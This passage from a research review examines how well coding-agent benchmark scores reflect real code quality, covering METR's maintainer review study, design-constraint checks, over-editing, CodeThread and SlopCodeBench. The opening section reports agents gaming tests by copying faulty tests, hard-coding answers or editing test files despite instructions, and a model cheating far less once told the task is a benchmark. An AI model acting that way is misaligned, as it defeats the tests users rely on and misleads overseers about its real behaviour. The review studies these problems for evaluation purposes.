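Good faith can't explain that class, though, or a function that counts its own calls. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes agents that mention in their reasoning the instruction not to game the tests and then ignore it. One of Vaid's experiments comes close to separating the two motives. The shared record included a note that the visible test was faulty, so agents had little reason to think the test expressed the user's wishes. Copying by GPT-4.1 fell from 86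 to 44 percent, so trust in the test may have accounted for about half of it. Copying by GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 95 to 81 percent.

ImpossibleBench plants its contradictions deliberately, but wrong tests also turn up in real projects, which is why SWE-bench needed screening. Agents also cheat when nobody has planted a contradiction. *EvilGenie* (2025) left the LiveCodeBench problems unaltered but made it easy to hard-code answers or edit the test files, and both Codex and Claude Code did some explicit reward hacking. Cursor, a coding tool company, has also found gaming in ordinary benchmark runs.

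A model that recognises an artificial test can also look better than it is. In a quick and tentative experiment, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt agents into cheating and added one line saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34 to 7 percent. The same line made almost no difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. When Anthropic examined Fable 5.2's internal states, it linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how far that awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

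## Passing patches that project maintainers would not merge (METR's review study)

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which patches to merge, and they may reject an honest patch that passes correct tests. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. It had asked maintainers to review agents' patches, nearly all of which had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. Even after correcting for how strict the maintainers were with human code, METR estimates that they would have rejected about half of the passing patches.

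METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, had suggested the same. It covered 18 tasks from two large repositories. Agents of early 2025 often wrote code that worked but needed changes before anyone could use it, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. METR's own staff reviewed the patches, which all came from one model.

### How the review worked

METR recruited four maintainers: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from runs that the research group Epoch AI had already done with five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

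METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project in its old state, and the maintainers reviewed it on GitHub much as they would any pull request. They did not know whether a person or a model had written it. They accepted the patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for each request, and estimated how far the patch had progressed towards being mergeable. To make allowances for the agents, METR removed stray debugging files and told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write any.

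Of the 296 AI patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed, and used the 31 to check this assumption. Those patches covered 27 issues, and a valid patch had failed the tests on only one of them.

### Correcting for strict reviewers

Developers disagree about code, so some rejections reflect the reviewer more than the patch. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written reference patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them. They rated the average human patch as about 90 percent of the way to a merge, so their objections were mostly small.

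METR therefore divides each acceptance rate by 0.68:

adjusted rate = raw rate / 0.68.

If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34 percent of tasks, the model's adjusted acceptance rate is 50 percent. The benchmark scores need no adjustment, because every reference patch passes the tests.

On this scale, the maintainers' rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points. The five models passed the tests on about 56 percent of the tasks, so the uncorrected gap implies that maintainers accepted a passing patch on about 21 percent of the tasks. They therefore accepted a little under two in five of the passing AI patches, compared with two in three of the human ones. The first share is about 55 percent of the second, which explains METR's "roughly half".

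The standard error of 2.7 leaves out the uncertainty in the 68 percent baseline, which comes from only 47 reviews. A rough calculation gives a range of 55 to 81 percent for the true baseline and about 18 to 30 points for the gap. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, since that code is in their projects today, which would have raised the baseline and made the agents look worse than they were.

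METR repeated the analysis with an easier standard, counting a patch as good enough if the maintainer judged it more than 80 percent of the way to a merge. About 85 percent of the human patches met roughly that standard. The agents' scores were still about half their benchmark scores, so minor objections to nearly finished patches can't explain most of the gap.

### A clear gap and an unclear trend

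METR also asked whether the gap was growing. The last column shows how much faster the benchmark score rose than the maintainers' rate, in percentage points per year.

| Project | Maintainers | Gap (standard error) | Difference in yearly gain (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 2 | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 1 | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 1 | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |
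| All three | 4 | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |

The gap appears in every project, but pytest's is more than twice as large as scikit-learn's. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its larger gap could reflect either a stricter project or a stricter reviewer.

The trend is much less certain. The overall difference of 9.6 points a year is significant only at the 10 percent level, and in scikit-learn it has the opposite sign. If the sample includes only models that led the field when they came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. METR calls this weak evidence. The blog Entropic Thoughts found that a constant merge rate fits the same data better than a rising one, and concluded that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. Five models are too few to support that conclusion, because with so few noisy points a flat line can easily fit better than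 a sloping one even when there is real improvement.

METR also expressed the gap as a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant that maintainers would merge the patch. Both figures involve some extrapolation, because most SWE-bench tasks take people similar amounts of time. METR is confident only that the tests overstate the horizon by a lot.

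### Why the maintainers said no

The review form offered three reasons for not merging a patch. "Core functionality" meant that the patch did not properly resolve the issue or had bugs, "breaks other code" meant that it damaged unrelated code, and "code quality" covered code that was verbose or did not follow the project's standards.

The mix of faults changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core functionality faults in its passing patches. Claude Opus 4 hardly raised the share of patches that maintainers accepted. On many tasks where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Claude Opus 4 wrote a passing patch whose main fault was poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement was mostly in code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

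Simon Ritter, an executive at the Java company Azul, noted in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) that maintainers rarely complained of damage to other code. He took this as a sign that passing patches work for the project, and put many of the quality complaints down to personal opinion. The low count of breakages is less reassuring than it sounds, because the patches had already passed the pass-to-pass tests, which catch the obvious regressions, and the maintainers had no tests to run that might have revealed others. Ritter is right that opinion plays a part, but the same maintainers also judged the human patches, so the 68 percent baseline allows for their tastes. Opinion also doesn't explain the patches that failed to fix the issue.

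Some quality faults have no effect on how the software behaves today. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a task in a C++ project that asks for a function called `LOG_WARNING()` to handle every warning. For a warning of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote code like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option is risky.\n";
std::cerr << "Use it only for old files.\n";
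```

Both lines go to the standard error stream, so a test of the output would give the same result if the code sent both through `LOG_WARNING()`. But if a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line will go there. Under the task's grading criteria, this is a reason to block the merge.

### Rules recorded only in code reviews

A newcomer to a project can often learn such rules only from old review discussions. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, collected rules of this kind from six projects and checked agents' patches against them. They call the rules design constraints, which are requirements that limit how a developer may build something, such as a convention that a function should pass errors up to its caller.

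A language model read the review threads six comments at a time and extracted each design suggestion with its reasons. It then compared the first and final versions of the code to see whether the contributor had followed each suggestion, and grouped suggestions about the same problem into one constraint. This produced 10,885 constraints. The researchers' software matched some of them to benchmark issues, and human annotators checked all 2,458 matches and kept 1,787, which cover 495 issues from SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro.

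Three language models then voted on whether each patch satisfied a constraint, violated it, or made changes that the constraint did not cover. In a sample of 318 patches, human experts agreed with the result of the vote 80.8 percent of the time.

| Agent and model | Benchmark | Passes the tests | Satisfies all constraints that apply | Violates at least one | None applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
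| Lingxi, Kimi K2 | Verified | 70% | 33% | 43% | 24% |
| Sonar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 74% | 39% | 37% | 24% |
| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | Verified | 77% | 43% | 36% | 21% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pro | 43% | 50% | 37% | 13% |

Yu and colleagues stress that fewer than half of the resolved issues fully satisfied the design constraints. This is a little harsh, because it counts patches to which no constraint applied as not satisfying them. Excluding those patches, the Gemini 3 Pro agent satisfied every constraint 54 percent of the time, and the Kimi K2 agent 43 percent.

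Whether a patch passed the tests was almost unrelated to whether it followed the constraints. On a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one, the strongest association for any agent was 0.12. Random errors by the judging models would weaken any real association, so the true figure may be somewhat higher. *SWE-Gate*, a benchmark from September 2026, turns reviewers' requirements into tests that a computer can run, so it doesn't rely on a model's judgment. It also reports many patches that pass the functional tests but violate those requirements.

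One constraint, from Django, is that the `lock()` function should catch only `BlockingIOError`, which Python raises when another process already holds the lock. An agent's patch caught `OSError`, a much broader class that includes unrelated failures. The patch to the shop's order importer made a similar mistake by treating every bad quantity as a blank.

Another Django issue concerned duplicate results from a database. Developers first fixed it by adding a call to `distinct()`, which passed all the tests, but they later withdrew the change because it did not handle duplicates correctly on PostgreSQL. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose one that uses `Exists()`. The Gemini 3 Pro agent also chose `distinct()`, and SWE-bench marked the task as resolved. Yu and colleagues present this as a design problem, but it is also a bug that a test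 on PostgreSQL might have caught.

The study's main weakness is that it has no human baseline like METR's 68 percent. Yu and colleagues found that some accepted human patches also break the constraints. The results therefore show that agents often break these rules, but not that they do so more often than people.

### Code that the task did not need

Agents' patches also tend to be long. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 patches that had passed their tasks' tests, written by 18 models running in GitHub's Copilot CLI agent. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer.

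A patch's length alone doesn't show whether its extra lines are necessary, so Goel and colleagues split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, undid one block at a time, and reran the task's tests. If the tests failed, the patch needed that block. In their example, a function called `parse_date` should return nothing for an empty text, and the agent's patch has four blocks: the fix, a type check, a debugging message and a renamed variable. The test fails only when the fix is undone, so the patch needs just one of the four blocks.

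Most of the extra material in the real patches was harmless or even useful. On SWE-bench Verified, 61 percent of the extra edits were to tests and 13 percent to documentation. Agents' patches also seemed to contain a slightly smaller share of extra program code than developers' patches. On average, 88.7 percent of the code blocks in agents' patches were needed to pass the tests, compared with 86.4 percent in developers' patches.

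That comparison depends on the oracle, because the tests miss some behaviour the developer intended. For each block that was not needed to pass the tests, a language model wrote small programs that called the changed code, and the researchers compared the results with and without the block. This gave them two broader definitions of needed code.

| A block counts as needed if undoing it... | Agents | Developers |
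|---|---|---|
| makes the task's tests fail | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| does that, or removes behaviour that the developer's patch also has | 92.5% | 97.0% |
| does that, or changes behaviour in any way | 97.8% | 97.0% |

The agents are 4.5 points behind the developers in the middle row, but that measure favours the developers by design. It uses their patch as the standard, so any block in that patch that changes behaviour automatically counts as needed. These three rows are weak evidence that agents clutter their code more than people do.

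The unneeded blocks are still a problem for reviewers, because 89 percent of them change what the program does, for example by suppressing an error on a nearby input. Of the 3,559 blocks the researchers examined this way, 1,586 changed behaviour that the developer's patch had left unchanged. Another 1,263 matched the developer's behaviour, so they were parts of the right fix that no test covered.

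Because the tests miss both kinds, they are a poor guide to what an agent should delete. Goel and colleagues removed every block that neither the agent's own tests nor the older regression tests needed. This removed about two thirds of the unneeded code, but more than half of the deleted blocks were needed, and 11 percent of the patches no longer passed the task's tests. GenProg's patches deleted untested features in much the same way. Asking the model to justify each part of its patch and drop any part it could not justify broke only 1.8 percent of patches, but found only about a third of the unneeded code.

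Models with similar benchmark scores can leave very different amounts of unneeded code. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each resolved about 81 percent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded blocks of code per task and Claude left 0.34. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks, models that resolved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. Goel and colleagues had not yet asked people which of these blocks they would remove.

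### Feedback, automatic checks and newer models

METR does not claim that agents are unable to write patches that maintainers would merge. The agents got one attempt, while human contributors can usually revise their work after a review, and a request for changes often leads to a merge.

Yu and colleagues gave agents the constraints for each issue and asked them to revise their patches, which gives some idea of how much feedback would help. The share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's patches that violated a constraint fell from 37.15 to 30.80 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 39.92 to 35.27 percent. After the revisions, every model except GPT-5 passed the tests slightly less often. A real review would probably help more than a list of rules, because a maintainer can point at a line and answer questions. Still, the results suggest that one round of written advice would leave many of the faults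 in place.

The maintainers in METR's study also reviewed patches without continuous integration (the automatic tests and style checks that projects run on each pull request), because METR could not run it on the old versions of the code. In normal use, an agent could read the results and fix many formatting faults before a person saw the patch. But the checks might also have exposed breakages that the maintainers missed.

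The age of the models matters more. The newest in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, and METR's *Notes* listed no repeat of the study by mid-November 2026. Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, expects such gaps to close fast. He argues that even a tenfold shortfall does not last long if capabilities double every three to six months, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

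FrontierCode, the source of the `LOG_WARNING()` example, is the closest later equivalent to METR's study. Maintainers of 36 projects helped write 150 tasks and decided which faults would block a merge. A patch with any such fault scores zero, and other patches score according to how many further criteria they meet. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8 percent on the full set and 13.4 percent on the 50 hardest tasks. These figures can't show whether the gap METR found has narrowed, because the tasks are different and deliberately difficult, and there is no blind review of human patches for comparison. Cognition, which made the benchmark, also sells a coding agent.

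Even repeating the study with the same four maintainers might not give a conclusive answer. Their approval is partly a guess about how well the code will hold up after it is merged, and METR expects that reviewers' standards may change as agents write and review more of the code.

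## Unnoticed changes in error handling that break the next task (CodeThread)

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested how agents' code affects the next task that builds on it. They gave coding agents the same task on two versions of a project. Human developers had written the relevant functions in one version, and an agent had rewritten them in the other. Both versions passed the project's existing tests, but agents usually did worse on the agent-written one. Their resolve rate was about 5 percentage points lower overall and 13.1 points lower in the worst case.

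### One issue, two starting points

The method, called CodeThread, turns an ordinary task in the style of SWE-bench into two steps.

1. The researchers take the old code and delete the bodies of the functions involved, 3.5 per task on average. They keep each function's name and arguments.
2. A language model that can see the original code describes what each missing function should do, including its return value, the errors it raises and its edge cases.
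3. An agent writes new bodies from this description. The result counts only if it passes every pass-to-pass test and fails every fail-to-pass test, which means that the old behaviour is back and the agent hasn't already resolved the issue.
4. The agent then tackles the original issue on top of its own version. In a separate run, the same model tackles the same issue on top of the human version. The benchmark's tests grade both patches.

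The issue, the tests and the model doing the second step are the same in both runs. If the resolve rates differ by more than chance would explain, the starting code must be the cause. Comparing agent-written projects with human-written ones couldn't show this, because the projects would also differ in difficulty and coding conventions.

Patel and colleagues began with 1,377 tasks from 78 repositories, drawn from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual, SWE-bench Pro and FeatBench, a set of feature requests. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and two models with public weights, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, and ran each model once per task and version.

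The third step removed many tasks, leaving GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 each with usable first versions for just over half of the 1,377. Some discarded attempts had failed to restore the old behaviour. In others, the agent had happened to fix the bug while rewriting the function, so the experiment leaves out some cases where the agent's code was better than the original. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the sample.

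### How far the resolve rate fell

The table shows how much each model's resolve rate changed, in percentage points, when it worked on agent code instead of human code. It covers only the tasks that all four models could attempt. The task counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Benchmark | Shared tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
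| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agent code did as well or better in four of the sixteen comparisons. These exceptions are weak evidence, as are some of the large drops. On FeatBench, Claude's gain of 6.2 points comes from a single task and GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points comes from two. GLM 4.7's drop of 13.1 points is much stronger evidence, since it means 34 fewer tasks resolved out of 259.

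The full results, which include tasks that only some of the models attempted, give a better idea of the usual effect. Across all benchmarks, the resolve rate fell by about 9 points for GLM 4.7, 5 for both MiniMax M2.5 and Claude, and 1 for GPT-5. Patel and colleagues point out that GPT-5 also resolved fewer tasks on human code, which left less room for a fall, so its smaller drop may not mean that it is any better at working with agent code.

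Refactoring tasks, which reorganise code without changing what it does, had the largest average drop, at 8.2 points. The drop was 6.3 points for feature requests and 4.1 for bug fixes. This order makes sense, because a refactoring usually touches more existing code than a bug fix. But there were only about 70 refactoring tasks, so the difference between 8.2 and 4.1 could easily be due to chance.

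### Three changes that the first tests missed

Patel and colleagues compared the two versions of each function and often found differences in which inputs it accepted or how it handled errors. They call these behaviors the function's input and error contract. An agent's version drifts from the contract if it adds or removes a check on the input, silently substitutes a default value, or raises or catches errors differently.

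One of their examples is a Python function that should refuse to combine two lists. Reduced to the part that matters, and with invented names, the two versions look like this:

```python
# Human version
def combine(a, b):
    if isinstance(a, list) and isinstance(b, list):
        raise TypeError("cannot combine two lists")
    return build(a, b)

# Agent's version
def combine(a, b):
    return build(a, b)
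```

The pass-to-pass tests did not catch the missing check, so the agent's version counted as a faithful restoration. In the second step, the agent edited a different function. A test for the new issue called the unchanged function with two lists, which should have raised an error. The agent's version returned a result instead, so the test failed.

Another example comes from Valkey, a database that can spread its data over several servers. It divides the data into 16,384 slots, and a function called `clusterManagerMoveSlot` moves a slot from one server to another. If a certain call fails, the human version returns 0 to report the failure. The agent's version first searches the error message for certain keywords, again shown here with invented names:

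```c
/* Human version */
if (!set_slot(server, slot, &err))
    return 0;

/* Agent's version */
if (!set_slot(server, slot, &err)) {
    if (contains_keyword(err))
        printf("%s\n", err);   /* then carries on */
    else
        return 0;
}
```

When a keyword matches, the program prints the message and continues as if the call had succeeded. The function's caller receives no error, like the billing module in the shop's order importer. The agent kept this error handling in its second patch, which made the new test fail.

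The second task was probably the bug report *cluster rebalance … fails with clusterManagerMoveSlot* (2024), by the user jdork0. Moving all the data off one server ended in an error, although the servers seemed fine afterwards. This error handling has to be precise, because the maintainers decided that the program could safely ignore the error only when it came from the server giving up the slot.

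Drift can also spread to later code. In a web interface written in TypeScript, the agent's first version added a `disabled` property to an option, so clicking the option no longer opened a dialog box. The second task was to add another option. The agent gave it the same property, and all nine tests for the new issue failed.

These examples don't show whether agents hide errors more often than people do, and the drift label covers removed checks as well as added ones. Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, compared AI and human code more directly, using a scanner that flags code likely to conceal a failure, such as a function that reports "ok" after it fails to save its data. The scanner found 0.435 serious cases per file in 955 files attributed to AI, compared with 0.242 in 955 matched human files. Parris suggests that training may be responsible, because a program that crashes tends to get a worse rating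 than one that returns a wrong answer, but the counts don't test that explanation. Parris also built the scanner, and some of the flagged code may hide errors for good reasons.

### Which differences predicted failure

In 454 pairs of runs, the agent resolved the issue on only one version. That was the human code in 292 pairs and the agent code in 162. If authorship made no difference, the split should have been about even.

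To find out what the failures had in common, Patel and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the 405 pairs with complete data. This statistical method estimates how each of several features shifts the odds between two outcomes. The twelve features included four standard measures of code complexity and length, each taken once after each step. They also included a label for drift in the first version and the difficulty of the task, judged by how often the other three models resolved it.

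The results are odds ratios. If an outcome has probability *p*, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and a feature's odds ratio is the number it multiplies those odds by. If the human version is the successful one in 55 percent of pairs without drift, its odds are 0.55/0.45, or 1.22. An odds ratio of 1.83 for drift raises them to 2.24, a probability of 69 percent. The analysis leaves out every task where both runs succeeded or both failed, so this ratio doesn't mean that drift makes an agent 83 percent more likely to fail.

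| Feature | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| More branching paths in the agent's first version | 0.92 (0.53 to 1.61) |
| More statements in the agent's first version | 0.92 (0.53 to 1.61) |
| Changed input checks or error handling in the first version | 1.83 (1.15 to 2.92) |
| More lines added by the second patch on agent code | 1.88 (1.02 to 3.46) |
| Easier task | 1.42 (1.12 to 1.78) |

None of the four measures of the first version's complexity and length came close to predicting where the next task would fail, though the intervals are wide enough to allow for a moderate effect in either direction. *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, an alternative write-up of the experiment, reports in its abstract that agent code did add more complexity and length than human code.

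The result for extra lines is harder to interpret because the agent writes those lines in the second patch, while it is succeeding or failing at the task. An agent that has misunderstood the problem may write more code, so the extra lines may result from the failure rather than cause it. The interval also only just excludes 1, which is weak evidence when the model tests twelve features at once.

Drift doesn't have the first of these problems, because it is already in the code before the second step begins. The effect of task difficulty also makes sense, because an agent working on human code will nearly always succeed at an easy task. If only one run succeeds, it is therefore more likely to be the one on human code.

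The drift labels came from a language model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, which compared the two versions of each function and treated the human-written one as correct. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 48 on whether the agent had changed the input checks or error handling. This check was fairly lenient because the person saw the model's label and reasoning first. When Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis with labels from another model, Kimi K2.6, the odds ratio for drift was 1.70, so the result doesn't depend on one model's labels.

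### How much of the gap drift explains

The twelve features, together with the model and the benchmark, help only a little in predicting which version will succeed. The regression has a McFadden R-squared of 0.069, where 0 means the predictors predict no better than the overall split alone and 1 means they predict every case perfectly.

Patel and colleagues also checked whether the drift directly caused the failures. From the 292 pairs in which only the human version led to success, they excluded 30 where the agent's first version was essentially the same. In 225 of the remaining 262, the difference between the two versions was still fully in place after the second patch. But DeepSeek-V4 Pro traced the failing test to that difference in only 54 of the 262 cases (20.6 percent). It classified 195 failures as unrelated and 12 as unclear. The human check of its drift labels did not cover these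 judgments about cause.

Many of the other four fifths of failures may have no cause in the starting code. Agents don't produce the same patch every time, so with only one run per version, some pairs will differ by luck. If luck explains all 162 cases where only the agent version led to success, it should also explain about 162 in the other direction. That leaves about 130 failures due to the agent's code, and 54 is about two fifths of 130. This estimate is rough, since some of the 162 successes may have come from agent code that was better. Several runs per task would have made it much easier to separate luck from the effect of who wrote the starting code.

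### Harder to build on, or already wrong?

Patel and colleagues describe the gap as a difference in maintainability, but the two-list example doesn't quite fit that description. The agent had no trouble understanding or extending the code in its second step. The test failed because the first version was missing a check that nobody had tested for until then.

The experiment may also be a little unfair to the agents. Developers wrote the tests for the second task with the human code in mind, so a test can fail because of a difference that is harmless in practice. The model-written descriptions can also mislead an agent. The published example, for Astropy's `_cstack` function, calls for a `ModelDefinitionError` if the inputs have incompatible dimensions, but Astropy's own function has no such check. An agent that followed this instruction would write code that differs from the human version.

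If hidden faults are the main problem, the gap should shrink when better tests check the first version. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) provides some evidence that it does. Cuadron and Gupta had newer models complete requests that built on either the developers' code or the model's own code from earlier requests. In this comparison, the model had to retry each earlier request until its code passed the hidden tests. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 96.5 percent of requests on the developers' code and 95.9 percent on its own. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 94.8 and 91.2 percent, and no model had a gap of more than 4 points.

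Cuadron and Gupta conclude that the cause is undetected mistakes rather than worse code. That is convincing for Opus 5.5, but less so for Opus 5, whose failure rate rose from 5.2 to 8.8 percent even though its earlier code had passed the hidden tests. That gap of about 4 points is not much smaller than CodeThread's average of about 5. The newer models and different tasks also make it hard to say how much of the improvement came from the better checks.

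It's also unclear whether people would have the same trouble as agents. Patel and colleagues did not test this, because they would have had to recruit many developers. *Echoes of AI* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which developers extended code that others had written, either with or without an AI assistant. It found no reliable evidence that the AI-assisted code was slower or faster to work with. But the developers who wrote that code used early assistants and could correct them, so the trial is weak evidence about code that an agent writes on its own.

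CodeThread also stops after two steps, so it couldn't test whether the damage grows over longer chains of changes, as Patel and colleagues expect. The second patch left most of the drift in place, so a third or fourth task would often start from code that contained it, along with whatever the second patch had added.

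## Code that agents extend again and again (SlopCodeBench)

SlopCodeBench tests agents on longer chains of changes than CodeThread's two steps. In each of its 36 problems, an agent writes a program from scratch and then extends its own code two to seven times as new requirements arrive. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), Orlanski, Roy and colleagues report that the best of 15 models passed all the tests at only 14.8 percent of the 196 stages. The code became more repetitive in about three quarters of the runs, and in a similar share, more of the code's complexity ended up in a few large functions.

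### A search tool in five stages

Orlanski and colleagues call each stage a checkpoint. The agent receives a written specification with examples and its own code from the previous checkpoint. It does not receive the earlier conversation, so it has to work out its earlier design from the code. The specification covers only the program's external behavior, such as its command-line options and output format, and the agent chooses the functions and files. Hidden tests then run the program and check its output, but the agent never sees the results.

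One of the problems asks for a tool that searches source code:

1. Search Python files for an exact text or a regular expression (a formula that describes a pattern of characters).
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files too.
3. Search by the structure of the code. The pattern `$X == $X`, for example, should match any comparison of an expression with itself.
4. Add selector rules, and fix the matching code automatically.
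5. Support Go, Rust and Java.

An agent that scatters Python-specific code through its first version has to rework it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth. The third checkpoint is the bigger test of the design, because structural search needs a parser for each language. A program with a main loop like this one would cope well:

```python
def search(text, rules, language):
    for rule in rules:
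        if language in rule.languages:
            yield from rule.find(text, language)
```

Each kind of rule does its own searching, so a new kind needs no change to the loop. Orlanski recommends a similar design in *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, a blog post about an earlier edition of the benchmark, and shows what agents wrote instead. At the third checkpoint, GPT-5.2-Codex wrote a search function of more than 140 lines that builds the same output record in four places, so anyone who changes the output format has to find all four. Claude Opus 4.5 did better by putting structural search in a separate class and adding one branch to the existing function.

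### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline. The first, erosion, is based on cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and is roughly the number of branching points plus one. Each function has a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code).

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

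erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions.

Suppose a program has one function of complexity 12 with 100 lines, and three functions of complexity 4 with 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 12 × 10 = 120, and each small one has a mass of 4 × 5 = 20. Erosion is 120/180, or 0.67.

The cutoff at 10 makes this score easy to lower. If a developer splits the large function into two 50-line functions with complexities of 6 and 7, no function exceeds 10 and erosion drops to zero, even though the program still makes the same decisions. The split may make the code easier to read, but a meaningless split would earn the same score.

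The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = lines flagged by a rule or duplicated elsewhere / all lines.

A set of 137 rules flags patterns such as a variable that the program uses only once. If the rules flag 30 lines in a 100-line program, 20 lines are duplicates, and 10 lines are in both groups, verbosity is 0.40, because each line counts only once.

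### Strict, isolated and core scores

Each checkpoint's tests in SlopCodeBench include all the tests from earlier checkpoints, so a low score can come from an old mistake as well as a new one. Under strict scoring, a program has to pass all of them. If an agent makes one mistake at the second of five checkpoints and never fixes it, its strict score is one out of five, even if everything it adds later is correct. Isolated scoring ignores the older tests, so the same agent would get four out of five. Core scoring counts only the new tests for behaviour that the specification states or shows outright, and leaves out the tests for error handling and less obvious cases.

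GPT-5.5 had the best strict score. Its three published scores make it possible to work out where it fell short.

| GPT-5.5's result at a checkpoint | Checkpoints | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every test | 29 | 14.8% |
| Passed all the new tests but failed an older one | 26 | 13.3% |
| Passed the core tests but failed another new test | 76 | 38.8% |
| Failed a core test | 65 | 33.2% |

Old errors and regressions alone account for 26 failures, far fewer than the 76 checkpoints where the agent handled the main cases but missed something else that was new. In half of the problems, GPT-5.5 did not pass every test at any checkpoint. The first checkpoint has no older tests, so in those problems the agent was already failing before it had any earlier code to extend.

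Averaged over the models, the core score fell from 64.6 percent at the first checkpoint to 35.5 percent at the last, and the isolated score fell from about 26 percent to under 7 percent. The agents' own earlier code may have caused the drop, but the later specifications may also be harder. To separate the two explanations, an agent would have to attempt the late checkpoints starting from someone else's sound code as well as from its own, and SlopCodeBench by design never replaces the agent's code.

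Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard had added several newer models by November 2026. Snorkel AI, a data company, helped fund the benchmark.

| Model and effort setting | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 | $3.84 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | $3.87 |
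| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 | $4.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 | $7.91 |

GPT-6 Astra has the highest strict score, but it beats GPT-5.5 by only three checkpoints. Cuadron and Gupta estimate that a SlopCodeBench score has a margin of error of 15.5 percentage points either way, because the benchmark has so few problems. That figure applies to scores near 50 percent. Near 15 percent, the margin would be about 11 points, which is still far larger than any difference in the strict column.

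The newer models are a little better at the core requirements, but their erosion is mostly no lower than GPT-5.5's. Verbosity has improved more. GPT-6 Astra scores 0.16 at its highest setting, compared with 0.32 for GPT-5.5, even though the list of rules has grown from 137 to 205, and a longer list should, if anything, flag more lines.

### How the code changed

Erosion rose in 77 percent of the original runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. The average number of highly complex functions per program rose from 3.6 to 23.7.

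The clearest example is `forge`, a program that manages computing resources from the command line. In Claude Opus 4.7's first version, the `main()` function had 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and it used Python's standard library to read the command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, Opus had replaced the library with its own loop, which handled each of seven options in two nearly identical branches. The function had grown to 240 lines and a complexity of 92, which raised its mass from about 80 to 1,425.

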